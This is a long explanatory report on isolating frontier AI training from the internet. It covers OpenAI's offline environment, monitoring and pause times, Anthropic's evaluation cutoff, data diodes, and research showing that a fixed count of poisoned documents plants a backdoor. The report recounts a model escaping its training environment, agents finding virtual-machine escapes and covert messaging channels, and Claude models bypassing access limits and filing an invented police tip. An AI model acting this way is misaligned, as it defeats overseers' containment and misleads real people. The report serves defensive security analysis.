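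In all of these AI projects, a company trained its model elsewhere and then brought it in. In March 2026, news outlets reported a Pentagon plan to go further and train companies' models on classified data. According to The Decoder, an accredited data center would combine a copy of a model with the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. The Pentagon planned to test first how well models performed with unclassified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, such training could make models' answers more accurate when a situation resembles past events that the public doesn't know about. Because the plan starts from a finished model, it would need far less data and computing power than building a frontier model from scratch.

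### How a frontier training campus compares

El Capitan shows that a classified site can run tens of thousands of accelerators as one machine, but commercial training clusters are larger. The AI company xAI started its Memphis cluster in 2024 with about 100,000 GPUs, more than twice El Capitan's accelerator count, and companies have since built bigger ones. These counts are only a rough guide to computing power because the chips differ. Still, an isolated frontier campus would have to apply classified building rules to a much bigger facility than El Capitan.

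The links between training sites would also need much more bandwidth than SIPRNet's. Its top listed speed of one gigabit per second is enough for email and video, but a one-terabyte set of gradients would take more than two hours to transfer. That is too slow for two data centers that need to exchange gradients many times during a run.

The number of users is less of an obstacle, since JWICS has over a million and a frontier laboratory needs at most a few thousand employees to work on training. But most people on JWICS read, write and send information, while AI researchers constantly change the software that runs on the most valuable machines. An isolated laboratory would need to give far fewer people much broader powers, so an attacker who took over one account could do more damage.

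Classified networks differ most from frontier laboratories in how quickly software changes. The Pentagon considers 30 days an ambitious target for bringing in a new model, and commercial products take months to reach AWS's classified regions. Researchers at a frontier laboratory may need to correct a failed experiment the same day. The DIA's method of writing software on an unclassified network would only partly help. The DIA mainly needs to protect the data its software handles, so programmers can do much of their work outside, but a frontier laboratory's training code is itself secret. An attacker could steal code written outside without crossing the gap, and researchers working inside would lose the ordinary tools that make the DIA's method attractive.

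Classified networks already take in a great deal of data, including live video from other continents. A pretraining dataset like the 10 terabytes rumored for GPT-4 could fit on a few disks, so size alone would not keep it out. Having people check it for sabotage would be much harder. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the military has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages awaiting classification work. At 3,000 characters a page, this is about 0.4 terabytes of text, or 4 percent of the rumored GPT-4 dataset. Deciding whether a page is secret is a different job from looking for sabotage, but the backlog suggests how slowly people review text.

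A laboratory could copy many features of classified networks with few changes, including the construction rules, separate wiring, encrypted links, repeated inspections and cleared operators. AWS has also shown that a company can reproduce a large commercial cloud behind an air gap and keep it running for years. No one has publicly shown that thousands of researchers can develop a frontier model inside such a system, with daily changes to the code and reinforcement learning tasks that need a wide range of tools.

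AI services on classified networks are isolated to protect the government's documents and questions, so they don't show that isolation can keep a model's weights from being stolen. When Microsoft put GPT-4 behind an air gap, OpenAI was still serving GPT-4 to the public from connected data centers, where a thief could have tried to steal the weights instead. The Pentagon's training plan, if carried out, would require keeping the weights inside the air gap as well, because a model trained on intelligence reports could reveal their contents. However, that training would be much smaller than a frontier run.

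## Cutting off the model while the data center stays connected

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each cut some of their models off from the live internet, although neither announced that it had disconnected its data centers or staff. OpenAI's restriction covers training and most testing of its frontier models. Anthropic's covers internal evaluations of its models.

The July attack on Hugging Face and the September 20 escape to a public chatbot led to OpenAI's restriction. After the escape, OpenAI paused its frontier training until October 1.

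### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI described its arrangement in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on October 23, three weeks after training restarted. According to a company statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI had built the offline environment by September 20, and the model that caused the pause got out of it. OpenAI spent the pause strengthening its boundary.

Because a model in development may not have finished its safety training, OpenAI lets it practise on a copy of the web during training, unlike in ordinary use. If a task asks when a certain bridge opened, for example, the model types a query into a browser, an index inside the environment returns results, and the model opens a stored copy of one of the pages. No request reaches a real website. The model can also run code and practise using applications in this environment.

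OpenAI puts several barriers around this environment. A sandbox limits what the model's programs can do, and a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) separates them from the hardware they share with other work. Network controls around the whole cluster block routes to the internet, so a program that escaped its virtual machine would still be confined to the cluster.

OpenAI also intends agents to work in isolation from one another in most training and testing, according to its account of the July incident, and Engadget reports that only authorized agents can now exchange messages. This helps with containment because an agent that discovers a weakness could otherwise tell the others, and they could all use it.

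OpenAI tests the boundary by attacking it, a practice called red-teaming. During the September pause, it had teams of agents, powered by the models with its strongest hacking skills, look for weaknesses. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that takes great effort to exploit or that would alert the monitors. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way for agents on separate tasks to exchange messages.

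OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep these attacks going, and uses the results to help decide whether a training run can proceed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants this documentation to develop into a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, but admits that AI models are hard to assess so rigorously. One difficulty is that training is supposed to produce a model more capable than the ones attacking the boundary. A boundary that held in October might fail against a model that OpenAI finishes in December, so a single round of tests would soon go out of date.

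OpenAI uses monitoring as well as the boundary. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Once they give the order, a newer system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Even if these targets are met, staff could take up to an hour to order a pause. A model with a route to the internet could do a great deal in that time, which is a good reason to have the boundary as well.

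### Anthropic's cutoff for evaluations

Anthropic acted on October 9 after reviewing its Claude models' actions in tests and in use by its own staff. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around limits on their access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported on July 30 and September 9.

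In response, Anthropic extended its existing restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes this as cutting off live web access for those evaluations. Anthropic also stopped using some public evaluations and moved others offline.

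According to The Tribune, the cutoff does not extend to training. Anthropic said it was reviewing records from its training environments and removing or repairing environments that reward a model for working around the restrictions on its tools. Leaving such rewards in place trains models to look for gaps in whatever boundary surrounds them, so this repair may matter as much as the cutoff. Anthropic also tested new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behavior. The Tribune reports that they stopped every case the company had found, though this is weaker evidence about cases it hasn't found yet.

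Neither company set an end date. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be. Anthropic will keep its restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. On November 18, OpenAI repeated that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access, and as of early December there is no public sign that it has relaxed the rule. Anthropic's last known statement about its restriction dates from October, so it is less certain that the restriction is still in place.

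### The services that stayed connected

Blocking a model's web browser removes only the most obvious connection. A training environment also depends on supporting services, and several of OpenAI's still had outside connections.

One of these services was Artifactory, a package manager made by another company. At the time of the July incident, OpenAI disabled internet access in the sandboxes for some tasks but still let models install packages through Artifactory. Although OpenAI hosted Artifactory itself, a package manager normally fetches new packages from public collections, so a sandbox that can send requests to it has an indirect connection to the internet.

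Name lookup is easier to overlook. Before connecting to a website, a program sends the site's name to a lookup service, which returns a numerical address. Almost every networked program uses this service, so engineers may think of it as basic infrastructure. OpenAI traced the September incident to a mistake in its name lookup configuration.

OpenAI had sensible reasons to keep its links for metrics, logging and authentication. Researchers use metrics to see whether a run is going well and logs to see what a model did, while authentication checks that a person or program is entitled to connect. But each of these services receives data from the computers OpenAI wants to isolate, including some from programs that the model wrote or influenced. This may help explain why OpenAI's agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the services that still gave them some internet access. Business Standard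 reports that OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors about the flaws.

In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet. A month later, one misconfigured service apparently was enough to allow internet access. OpenAI was still introducing some of its stronger requirements, so the controls may not yet have covered every part of the environment. Industrial plant operators have had similar trouble with connections they had forgotten or never knew about.

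A full air gap would forbid all of these links, since each moves data automatically. People would have to carry the logs out by hand. This would conflict with OpenAI's monitoring, which depends on staff hearing about a problem within half an hour. A laboratory could avoid the conflict by running the monitors inside the isolated network, with guards or engineers on site to respond. It could also send out a very simple alarm signal, but this would require keeping one connection.

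It isn't clear how many of OpenAI's outside links survived the October changes. The company said in November that it cuts the whole cluster off, which probably means that nothing running in the cluster can open a connection to the public internet, while staff and a few approved services can still get through. Taken literally, the statement would mean that a researcher in another city had no way to start a training run. The likelier reading also fits OpenAI's stated aim. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company as saying that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access" by a frontier model, which is less demanding than having no connection at all.

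### What a model may not learn offline

OpenAI says that training does not need the live internet. This is plausible for many tasks, and using stored copies of web pages has some advantages. A stored page stays the same between attempts, so a researcher can compare two versions of a model on the same task. Thousands of copies of the model can also open the page at once without overloading the original website.

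The copy is less useful when a website has to respond to something new. A stored shopping page can show a price, but it can't take an order unless somebody has built a working imitation of the shop behind it. Developers can build imitations of common applications, and OpenAI says its models practise with applications offline. But each imitation takes work and behaves only as its makers expected. Real websites change their layouts, reject passwords, go down in the middle of a task and use tests to block automated visitors. A model that has practised only on imitations without these problems may handle them badly.

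OpenAI sells agents such as Dots that browse the web and operate applications for customers, as Engadget points out. If offline training makes those agents worse, the company will be under commercial pressure to restore live access. OpenAI has not published a comparison of similar models trained offline and with the live web, so outsiders can't tell whether there is a loss or how large it is.

An offline model also has no contact with the people who use real websites. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model filled in a police tip form with invented information and submitted it. The police system marked the tip as spam and did not forward it, according to The Tribune. In a copy of that website, nobody would have received the tip. This is much safer, and it lets a developer correct the mistake before it affects anyone. But the developer has to notice that submitting the form was wrong and build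 a penalty into the task. Otherwise the model may learn that submitting false information has no consequences, and do the same on the live web.

Offline evaluations raise a related problem, because the developer may fail to learn something about the model. OpenAI doesn't claim that every test can run offline, and Anthropic dropped some public tests. A test on stored pages can show whether a model finds the right answer, but it less reliably shows what the model does when a real website blocks its way, which is the kind of situation in which Claude misbehaved. A capable model might also recognize that the pages are copies and behave better than it would on the real web.

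*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* calls the new approach a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how well it will work in practice. The anonymous OpenAI security engineer who complained about calls to disconnect the models was more hopeful about containment, calling it harder than it sounds but still tractable.

### What the changes cost

OpenAI has described the burden mostly as lost time. After the July incident, it separately checked each kind of work it had paused on its research clusters before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many training and testing jobs involving its Astra model were waiting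 to move to more secure systems. Fortune noted that smaller-scale training and evaluation continued.

The September pause added 11 days, bringing the two pauses to about three and a half weeks. This total is only a rough measure of the delay because the pauses covered different work. It leaves out the jobs that waited longer and the engineers' time.

Monitoring also takes ongoing computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that it used roughly 20 percent as much as the model activity it monitored, though the figure varied a great deal between kinds of work. Red-teaming needs additional computing power, but OpenAI hasn't said how much. A laboratory with a full air gap might still want both monitoring and red-teaming, because isolation doesn't reveal whether a model is trying to get out.

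In a later statement, OpenAI said that it had also lost ground to competitors because of its pause. InfoCom reported on December 1 that the company described the pause as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind. This gives it a reason to emphasize the ground it lost, for which it gave no figure. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any security incident, so the six weeks should not count as a delay caused by isolation.

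Much of the reported delay came from rebuilding a training environment that was already in use. A laboratory that planned for offline training from the start could avoid most of that delay, though it would still have to build a copy of the web and keep it current. Neither company has published how much that costs or how much it slows research, so it is hard to judge whether offline training is practical in the long run.

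### What stays exposed

OpenAI's researchers still work on the cluster remotely, so the company avoids the move to the data centers that Steven Adler described. The weights remain in a connected facility, so the defense against theft is much the same as before.

MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) summarizes that defense as OpenAI described it that year. Researchers signed in through a Microsoft identity service that looked for abnormal logins, received only the access their work required, and needed approval from more than one person to reach sensitive resources. The details may have changed since then, but these controls rely on software to decide whom to let in, and the offline environment does not strengthen them.

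The restriction also applies to only part of a model's life. ITHome reports that once OpenAI moves a model from research into internal use, employees can give it access to much more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code, and internal infrastructure. By then OpenAI has more evidence about how the model behaves, and it relies on that and on monitoring more than on isolation. But a model at this stage can work on the software that researchers use to train the next one. If researchers approve its code and run it in the training cluster, any hidden flaw in that code gets in too.

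## Bringing training data, code and updates in

A laboratory behind a full air gap would have to import everything its researchers didn't make themselves, including text and video for pretraining, ratings from human reviewers, tasks for reinforcement learning, open-source software, drivers, firmware, security patches and licence files. Most of this is small enough to carry in, but checking it for tampering is much harder.

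### Disks, diodes and cross-domain solutions

The simplest method is for someone to carry the data in on a disk. *Data transfers* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, sets out how this should work. Staff should scan everything for malicious and active content (files that can run code when opened) and quarantine whatever fails until someone has reviewed it. They should log every transfer, ideally recording who authorized it, what was moved and why. For Secret and Top Secret systems, someone must check the whole log at least monthly.

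Infected USB drives have carried malware into isolated networks, and a drive that leaves one can carry secrets out. Write-once discs reduce the risk of leaks, but they hold little data. The text for one frontier model could fill more than 170,000 CDs, at about 700 megabytes each. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes manual CD burning as a cumbersome way to move data between the US military's unclassified and classified systems.

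A data diode replaces the courier with a one-way cable. BAE Systems' *Data Diode* describes a device that receives a signal on one port and retransmits it on another, with a server at each end connected by one-way optical fiber. NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE*, a catalogue entry for a similar product, calls the sending server the "pitcher" and the receiving server the "catcher". No software setting can reverse the flow, because the hardware has no return path.

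This causes a problem because in ordinary file transfer, the receiver confirms each piece of a file and the sender repeats any piece that goes missing. With a diode, the pitcher gets no confirmation that the file arrived. Grzybowski and Morse (2023), in *The Secure Container Image Mirror*, ran into this at Sandia National Laboratories, where they built a service that copies software through a diode. They planned to resend files periodically in case some were lost while the diode was down.

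An inward diode is a strong defense against theft because nothing can leave through it. It protects much less against sabotage, since it lets in infected files as well as clean ones. It is also a physical link, so it breaks the strict definition of an air gap, although Cisco's *Modern Air-Gapped Mission-Critical Networks* (2026) includes a diode in a design that the company calls air-gapped. A diode may leak less than a courier does, since no disk travels back.

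A cross-domain solution adds inspection. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), an Australian government guide, describes it as a way to securely connect networks with different security policies and levels of trust. Such a solution might check that a file's contents match its stated type, scan it for viruses, and reject anything its rules don't allow. Boeing describes a product with a separate group of servers for each direction. Some cross-domain solutions contain a diode, but others, including Boeing's, pass data both ways and so leave a controlled path out.

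*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes its approach as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in each flow of data. The NCSC warns against treating it as a box that an organization can buy and install. Looking at each flow suits a frontier laboratory, because a video file, a software library and a chip's firmware can each hide a different threat.

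### How long the data would take to cross

Text is easy to move. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes each, would take up 120 terabytes. A diode that carries 10 gigabits a second, the speed of the product in NATO's catalogue, would need about 27 hours to import it. Owl Cyber Defense (2025) advertises diodes that transfer files at up to 100 gigabits a second, which would cut this to less than three hours.

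The laboratory may have to import more data than it uses. Developers discard much of the text they collect, and their methods for choosing what to keep are valuable secrets. To protect those methods, the laboratory might import the raw text and filter it inside the air gap. If it kept 5% of the text, it would need to import 2.4 petabytes.

The table also includes 10 petabytes of video and 100,000 reinforcement learning tasks, each with two gigabytes of software. All these sizes are assumptions, and the times assume that the diode runs at full speed without stopping.

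| Material | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second | 20-terabyte disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text | 120 terabytes | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 6 |
| Software for 100,000 tasks | 200 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 10 |
| Raw text | 2.4 petabytes | 22 days | 2.2 days | 120 |
| Video | 10 petabytes | 93 days | 9.3 days | 500 |

Sending everything twice, to make up for the missing confirmations, would double the transfer times.

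Carrying data in on disks can be faster than sending it through the slower diode. A hard disk that writes 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours to fill and another 22 hours to read. Six disks filled in parallel would bring in the text in about two days. With equipment for 50 disks at a time, staff could bring in the video in about ten days, compared with three months through the slower diode.

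Transferring many small items can take longer than these figures suggest. At Sandia, the median transfer time was about three and a half minutes for one container image, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. When the diode was working badly, a transfer could take up to two and a half days. At the median speed, sending 100,000 images one after another would take about eight months, compared with less than two days for the same material in the table. Sandia's service supported six teams and had moved only hundreds of images, so a laboratory would need to build a much larger system and design it for the number of files as well as their total size.

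### Why nobody can reliably screen the data

In the SL5 design, everything from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors check text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other inputs built to make a model fail. Thiergart and colleagues want stricter thresholds for the riskiest material, such as training data and code for the laboratory's infrastructure. The laboratory records which version of a detector checked each item, so that it can check old data again when the detectors improve.

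The draft calls the best available defenses "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It still requires the staging area and investment in detection research, but describes the necessary breakthroughs as uncertain.

Poisoned training data is hard to guard against because an attacker can need about as many poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. People had often assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more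 data, as in ordinary training.

Souly and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

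One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. In the largest model, those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The attack worked even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

If 250 poisoned documents are also enough for a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, human review has little chance of finding them. At 1,000 tokens a document, the corpus holds 30 billion documents. Reviewers who read a random million would have less than a one percent chance of seeing any of the 250. At a minute each, those million documents would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Automated detectors can scan every document, but if they wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, reviewers would have 30 million to read, which would take one person about 250 years. This helps explain why the SL5 draft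 lets a laboratory review only a sample of what its detectors flag.

The result may not generalize. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of this imagined corpus, so the number of poisoned examples needed might change at a larger scale. The backdoor was also very simple, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complex one, such as one that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in certain situations, would need more examples. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that developers use to make a finished model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

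The gibberish documents would also be easy to catch because random tokens look nothing like normal writing, so a real attacker would probably write something more natural. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model secret responses that never appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for those responses would find nothing.

An air gap probably makes a backdoor harder to use, because the attacker has to get the trigger to the model as well as the poisoned data. Someone outside can type a trigger phrase into a public chatbot but not into a model that only the laboratory's staff use. However, the trigger could arrive in a later shipment of data, or it could be something that occurs anyway, such as a date or the name of a common program. The air gap also doesn't help the laboratory find a backdoor.

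### Human feedback and practice tasks

After pretraining, developers teach a model with examples and ratings from people. These files are small. A million ratings at 10 kilobytes each come to 10 gigabytes, which the slower diode could carry in eight seconds. But many of these people are outside contractors, and they often need to see the model's output to rate it. A laboratory would have to send that output outside, bring the contractors inside, or do without their ratings.

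A hostile contractor could also poison the feedback. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply whenever a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They cite earlier work by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative. One contractor could write that many in a few days. But a laboratory knows who its contractors are, so it can vet them and compare their work, which it can't do with the people who write web pages.

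Reinforcement learning tasks are part data and part software. A programming task might include a broken program, the libraries it needs and a test that checks whether the model has fixed it. Any of these could contain malware. The test could also be wrong and reward bad behavior, for example by accepting a repair that opens a security hole. A virus scanner wouldn't detect a faulty test because it isn't malware. Staff could write all the tasks inside the network, but they would still need outside material to work from. Even an offline copy of the web like OpenAI's needs new pages from time to time, and each update would have to pass through the staging area.

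### One update, from the internet to the cluster

Suppose a laboratory's training code uses an open-source library, and the library's maintainers fix a security flaw in it. The laboratory would bring in the new version in six steps.

Staff first copy the library, and every other package it depends on, to a mirror, which is a private collection of approved software. If even a minor package were missing, the installation would fail inside the network. The US Air Force keeps such a collection, called Iron Bank. GovCIO Media's *Air Force’s Software Factory is Moving Iron Bank to Classified Levels* describes plans to extend it to Secret and Top Secret systems.

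Staff then check the publishers' cryptographic signatures to verify where the files came from.

Next, the laboratory scans the files for malware and known flaws. Sandia's service blocks an image if its worst known flaw is above a chosen level of severity. This rule caused trouble because some flaws had no severity rating. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* argues that checks at a boundary usually establish where a file came from and whether it contains known malware, but not which components it is made of. Sonatype sells software that lists those components, so it has an interest in the argument, but it also gives an example that counts against such tools. A scan of flight control software found no problems, partly because a third of the components had no usable version number. The tool could identify them by name but couldn't match them to any list of vulnerable versions.

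The laboratory now adds its own signature to the approved package. Sandia used a similar method, calculating a short code from each file and a secret key. If anyone changes the file on the way, the code no longer matches.

A courier or a diode takes the package across, and a computer inside checks the code again. Sandia's team had found no mismatches when it reported its results.

Finally, staff install the new version on a test system and run a small training job. If the new version works properly, they release it to researchers. Code going into a weight enclave would still have to go through the enclave's own testing and signing.

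Drivers and firmware follow much the same route, but the laboratory can inspect less of what it installs because manufacturers often don't release the source code. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and to check the signature with keys built into the hardware. This stops an insider or intruder from installing altered firmware, but it doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the manufacturer.

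Licences are a smaller nuisance. Much modern equipment contacts its maker to confirm that the customer has paid. Cisco lets its router customers avoid this by exchanging codes with the company by hand, typically once every three years, or by using a licence that lasts as long as the hardware. A laboratory would need a similar arrangement with each supplier, and it may not know in advance which products need one. The personal blog tianpan.co suggests blocking all outgoing traffic on an ordinary system and seeing what breaks. It claims, without giving a source, that most teams find between five and 15 outside connections they didn't know about.

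### How many changes a laboratory would have to import

Frontier laboratories don't publish how often they change their training code, so any figure is a guess. If 1,000 researchers and engineers at one laboratory each made one change every working day, they would make about 250,000 changes a year. Behind a full air gap, they would write nearly all of this code inside the network, so it wouldn't need to cross the boundary. But if one change in ten had to run inside a weight enclave, the laboratory would need to test and sign about 100 changes a day. The enclave could slow researchers down more than a full air gap would.

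Outside software changes less often. Suppose the laboratory's code relies on 500 outside packages and each one releases a new version every two months. That is 3,000 releases a year, or about 58 a week. If a reviewer spent an hour on each, two people could keep up. A more serious, full-day review of each would need about 12 people, which a large AI company could easily afford. The laboratory could also skip releases it doesn't need. Sonatype describes a scan that reported 47 problems in a project's supporting tools. The main one was in a component that was used only for testing and never reached the finished product.

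These estimates leave out new packages that researchers want to try, which may be the more frustrating part of the work. Someone who wants to test an idea this afternoon won't want to wait for next week's shipment. AI coding assistants could increase requests for packages, and Sonatype warns that an assistant can't tell a genuine package from a malicious imitation published last week under a similar name.

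Transfers across the air gap can be fast if the laboratory automates them, as the US military does with its cross-domain solution for software, which Mohseni presents as a faster alternative to burning CDs. GovCIO Media's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment* reports that some American defense programs deliver patches in as little as an hour, although it doesn't say that those patches crossed an air gap. When people carry disks by hand, the delay depends mostly on how often the program makes transfers. According to Sonatype, a fix takes days to arrive if a program makes transfers every week, but can take three months if it treats each transfer as an exceptional event.

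### Late patches and compromised ones

When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This is a strong reason to patch internet-connected systems quickly, but a delay of a week or two is less dangerous on an isolated network, where an outside attacker first needs a way in.

But attackers can also use a patch to get in. In 2020, security researchers discovered that hackers had broken into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had altered the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion, so the company unknowingly signed their code and sent it out in ordinary updates. Up to 18,000 customers received it, although the hackers exploited only a small fraction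 of them.

Most of the six steps would not have stopped this update. Its signature was genuine, and scanners could not yet detect the malware. A short test would probably have missed it too, because the malware did nothing noticeable for up to two weeks. An air gap would have helped afterwards, since the malware needed the internet to receive instructions from its operators. But malware can also be programmed in advance, for example to quietly corrupt training runs, and then it doesn't need to contact anyone.

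Attackers can also compromise software by earning its maintainers' trust. XZ Utils is a set of free data compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained it, then added a backdoor that could give an attacker control of certain computers over the network. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

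Checking the signature wouldn't have helped here either, because the attacker was authorized to publish the software. But the script that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code, so a laboratory that built its own copy from that code would have avoided this attack. The extra work is probably worthwhile for software that runs close to the weights.

Waiting to install new releases can also protect a laboratory, because somebody else may find the problem first. Freund revealed the XZ backdoor about five weeks after the first infected version came out, so a laboratory that held every new release for six weeks would have avoided it. The same rule would have failed against SolarWinds, whose infected updates circulated for about nine months. Waiting also works only if staff on the isolated network learn about newly discovered flaws, which requires someone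 to bring in an updated list. Sonatype recommends carrying in such lists on a regular schedule and checking all installed software against them.

For most software on an isolated network, waiting several weeks to install a patch seems less risky than rushing it in, since outside attackers can't easily reach the unpatched flaw. Software that keeps the model contained, such as virtual machines and network controls, is an exception. The model is already inside the air gap, so isolation doesn't keep it away from flaws in that software, and OpenAI's agents have shown that they can find unpublished flaws of this kind. A laboratory should therefore bring in these patches as soon as it can test them. That would leave it less time to check them than other updates, even though they matter most for containment, and an attacker who knew this would have a good reason to target them.

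## Researchers working inside an isolated network

A laboratory can bring datasets and software across an air gap in planned shipments, but its researchers' needs are harder to predict. They look up error messages, check on training runs from home, and increasingly leave the programming to an AI model running in another building. A full air gap would interfere with all of this. No laboratory has published a measurement of how much it would slow research, so any figure for the slowdown is a forecast or a guess.

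### A working day

Suppose a researcher at an isolated laboratory leaves her phone, watch and earphones in a locker and enters the secure area. On her terminal there, she can use the laboratory's code, internal messages and experiment results, but not the web. Her outside email and calendar are on an ordinary computer in another part of the building, which is not connected to the isolated network.

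When a researcher's program fails with an error she doesn't recognize, she first searches the laboratory's stored copies of manuals, papers and programming forums. If the answer isn't there, she memorizes the message, walks to an internet-connected computer, looks it up, walks back and types in the solution. She has to be careful what she searches for online, because her queries could reveal to an outsider what the laboratory is working on.

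A researcher who wants to try a method from a new paper can read the paper outside the isolated network, but she has to request the accompanying code, which then goes through the staging area. She works on something else while she waits. If she wants to show one of her own charts at a conference, she has to ask a reviewer to release it. The reviewer has to understand the research well enough to judge whether the chart reveals a secret method.

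If two authorized people must always be present, a researcher has to leave when her last colleague does. She can't check from home whether the overnight run has crashed.

Some researchers already work under milder restrictions. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI limits which employees can access sensitive information and where they may discuss it, a practice the company calls "information tenting". Its computers block outside connections unless someone approves them. These measures are far from an air gap, but isolation would add to restrictions that staff already work under.

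### Time, equipment and night shifts

By a rough calculation, a researcher without a local library loses more time to looking things up than to going through the secure entrance. Suppose she needs to look something up eight times a day, and each trip to the outside computer takes ten minutes. She loses 80 minutes, or 17 percent of an eight-hour day. If she can find three-quarters of the answers in a local library of stored copies, she loses only 20 minutes. Going through the secure entrance four times a day at five minutes each takes another 20, so she loses about 8 percent of her day in total with the library and 21 percent without it. Text takes up little space, so a local library looks like one of the cheapest ways to make isolation bearable.

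The time lost waiting for approvals is harder to measure. If a request takes two days, a researcher with other experiments to work on may lose very little, while one whose whole project depends on the answer loses both days. Delays and paperwork also discourage people from asking, and nobody records the experiments they skip as a result. A researcher who would happily spend an hour trying a new software library may not bother if she has to justify it on a form.

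Crashes outside working hours cost money more directly. If a training run uses 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, the idle cluster costs $200,000 an hour. An engineer who could have restarted the run from home in half an hour might need two hours to reach the secure building and restart it there, which would add $300,000 to the cost of the crash. The laboratory would probably keep a night shift instead. Having two people present at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people after allowing for holidays and illness. Their pay would be small compared with the cost of the cluster, but few skilled engineers want to work nights.

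The laboratory would also have to duplicate some equipment and services. Each researcher needs access to an ordinary computer as well as a secure terminal, and someone has to set up and maintain isolated versions of services that companies usually rent online, such as messaging, document editing and code storage. A frontier laboratory can afford this, but it would also need to reserve some of its scarce AI chips for uses it could previously have moved to a public cloud.

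### Who could work there

Isolation would leave a laboratory with fewer people it could hire, and how many fewer depends on who does the vetting. Normally, only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, looked at researchers with papers at a major AI conference in 2022 and counted roughly the top fifth as leading researchers. It estimated that 38 percent of the leading researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

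These figures show where researchers studied rather than their citizenship, and many of those who studied abroad have since become US citizens. The figures cover universities as well as companies. Still, a laboratory that needed a government clearance for every researcher would probably lose a large share of its team.

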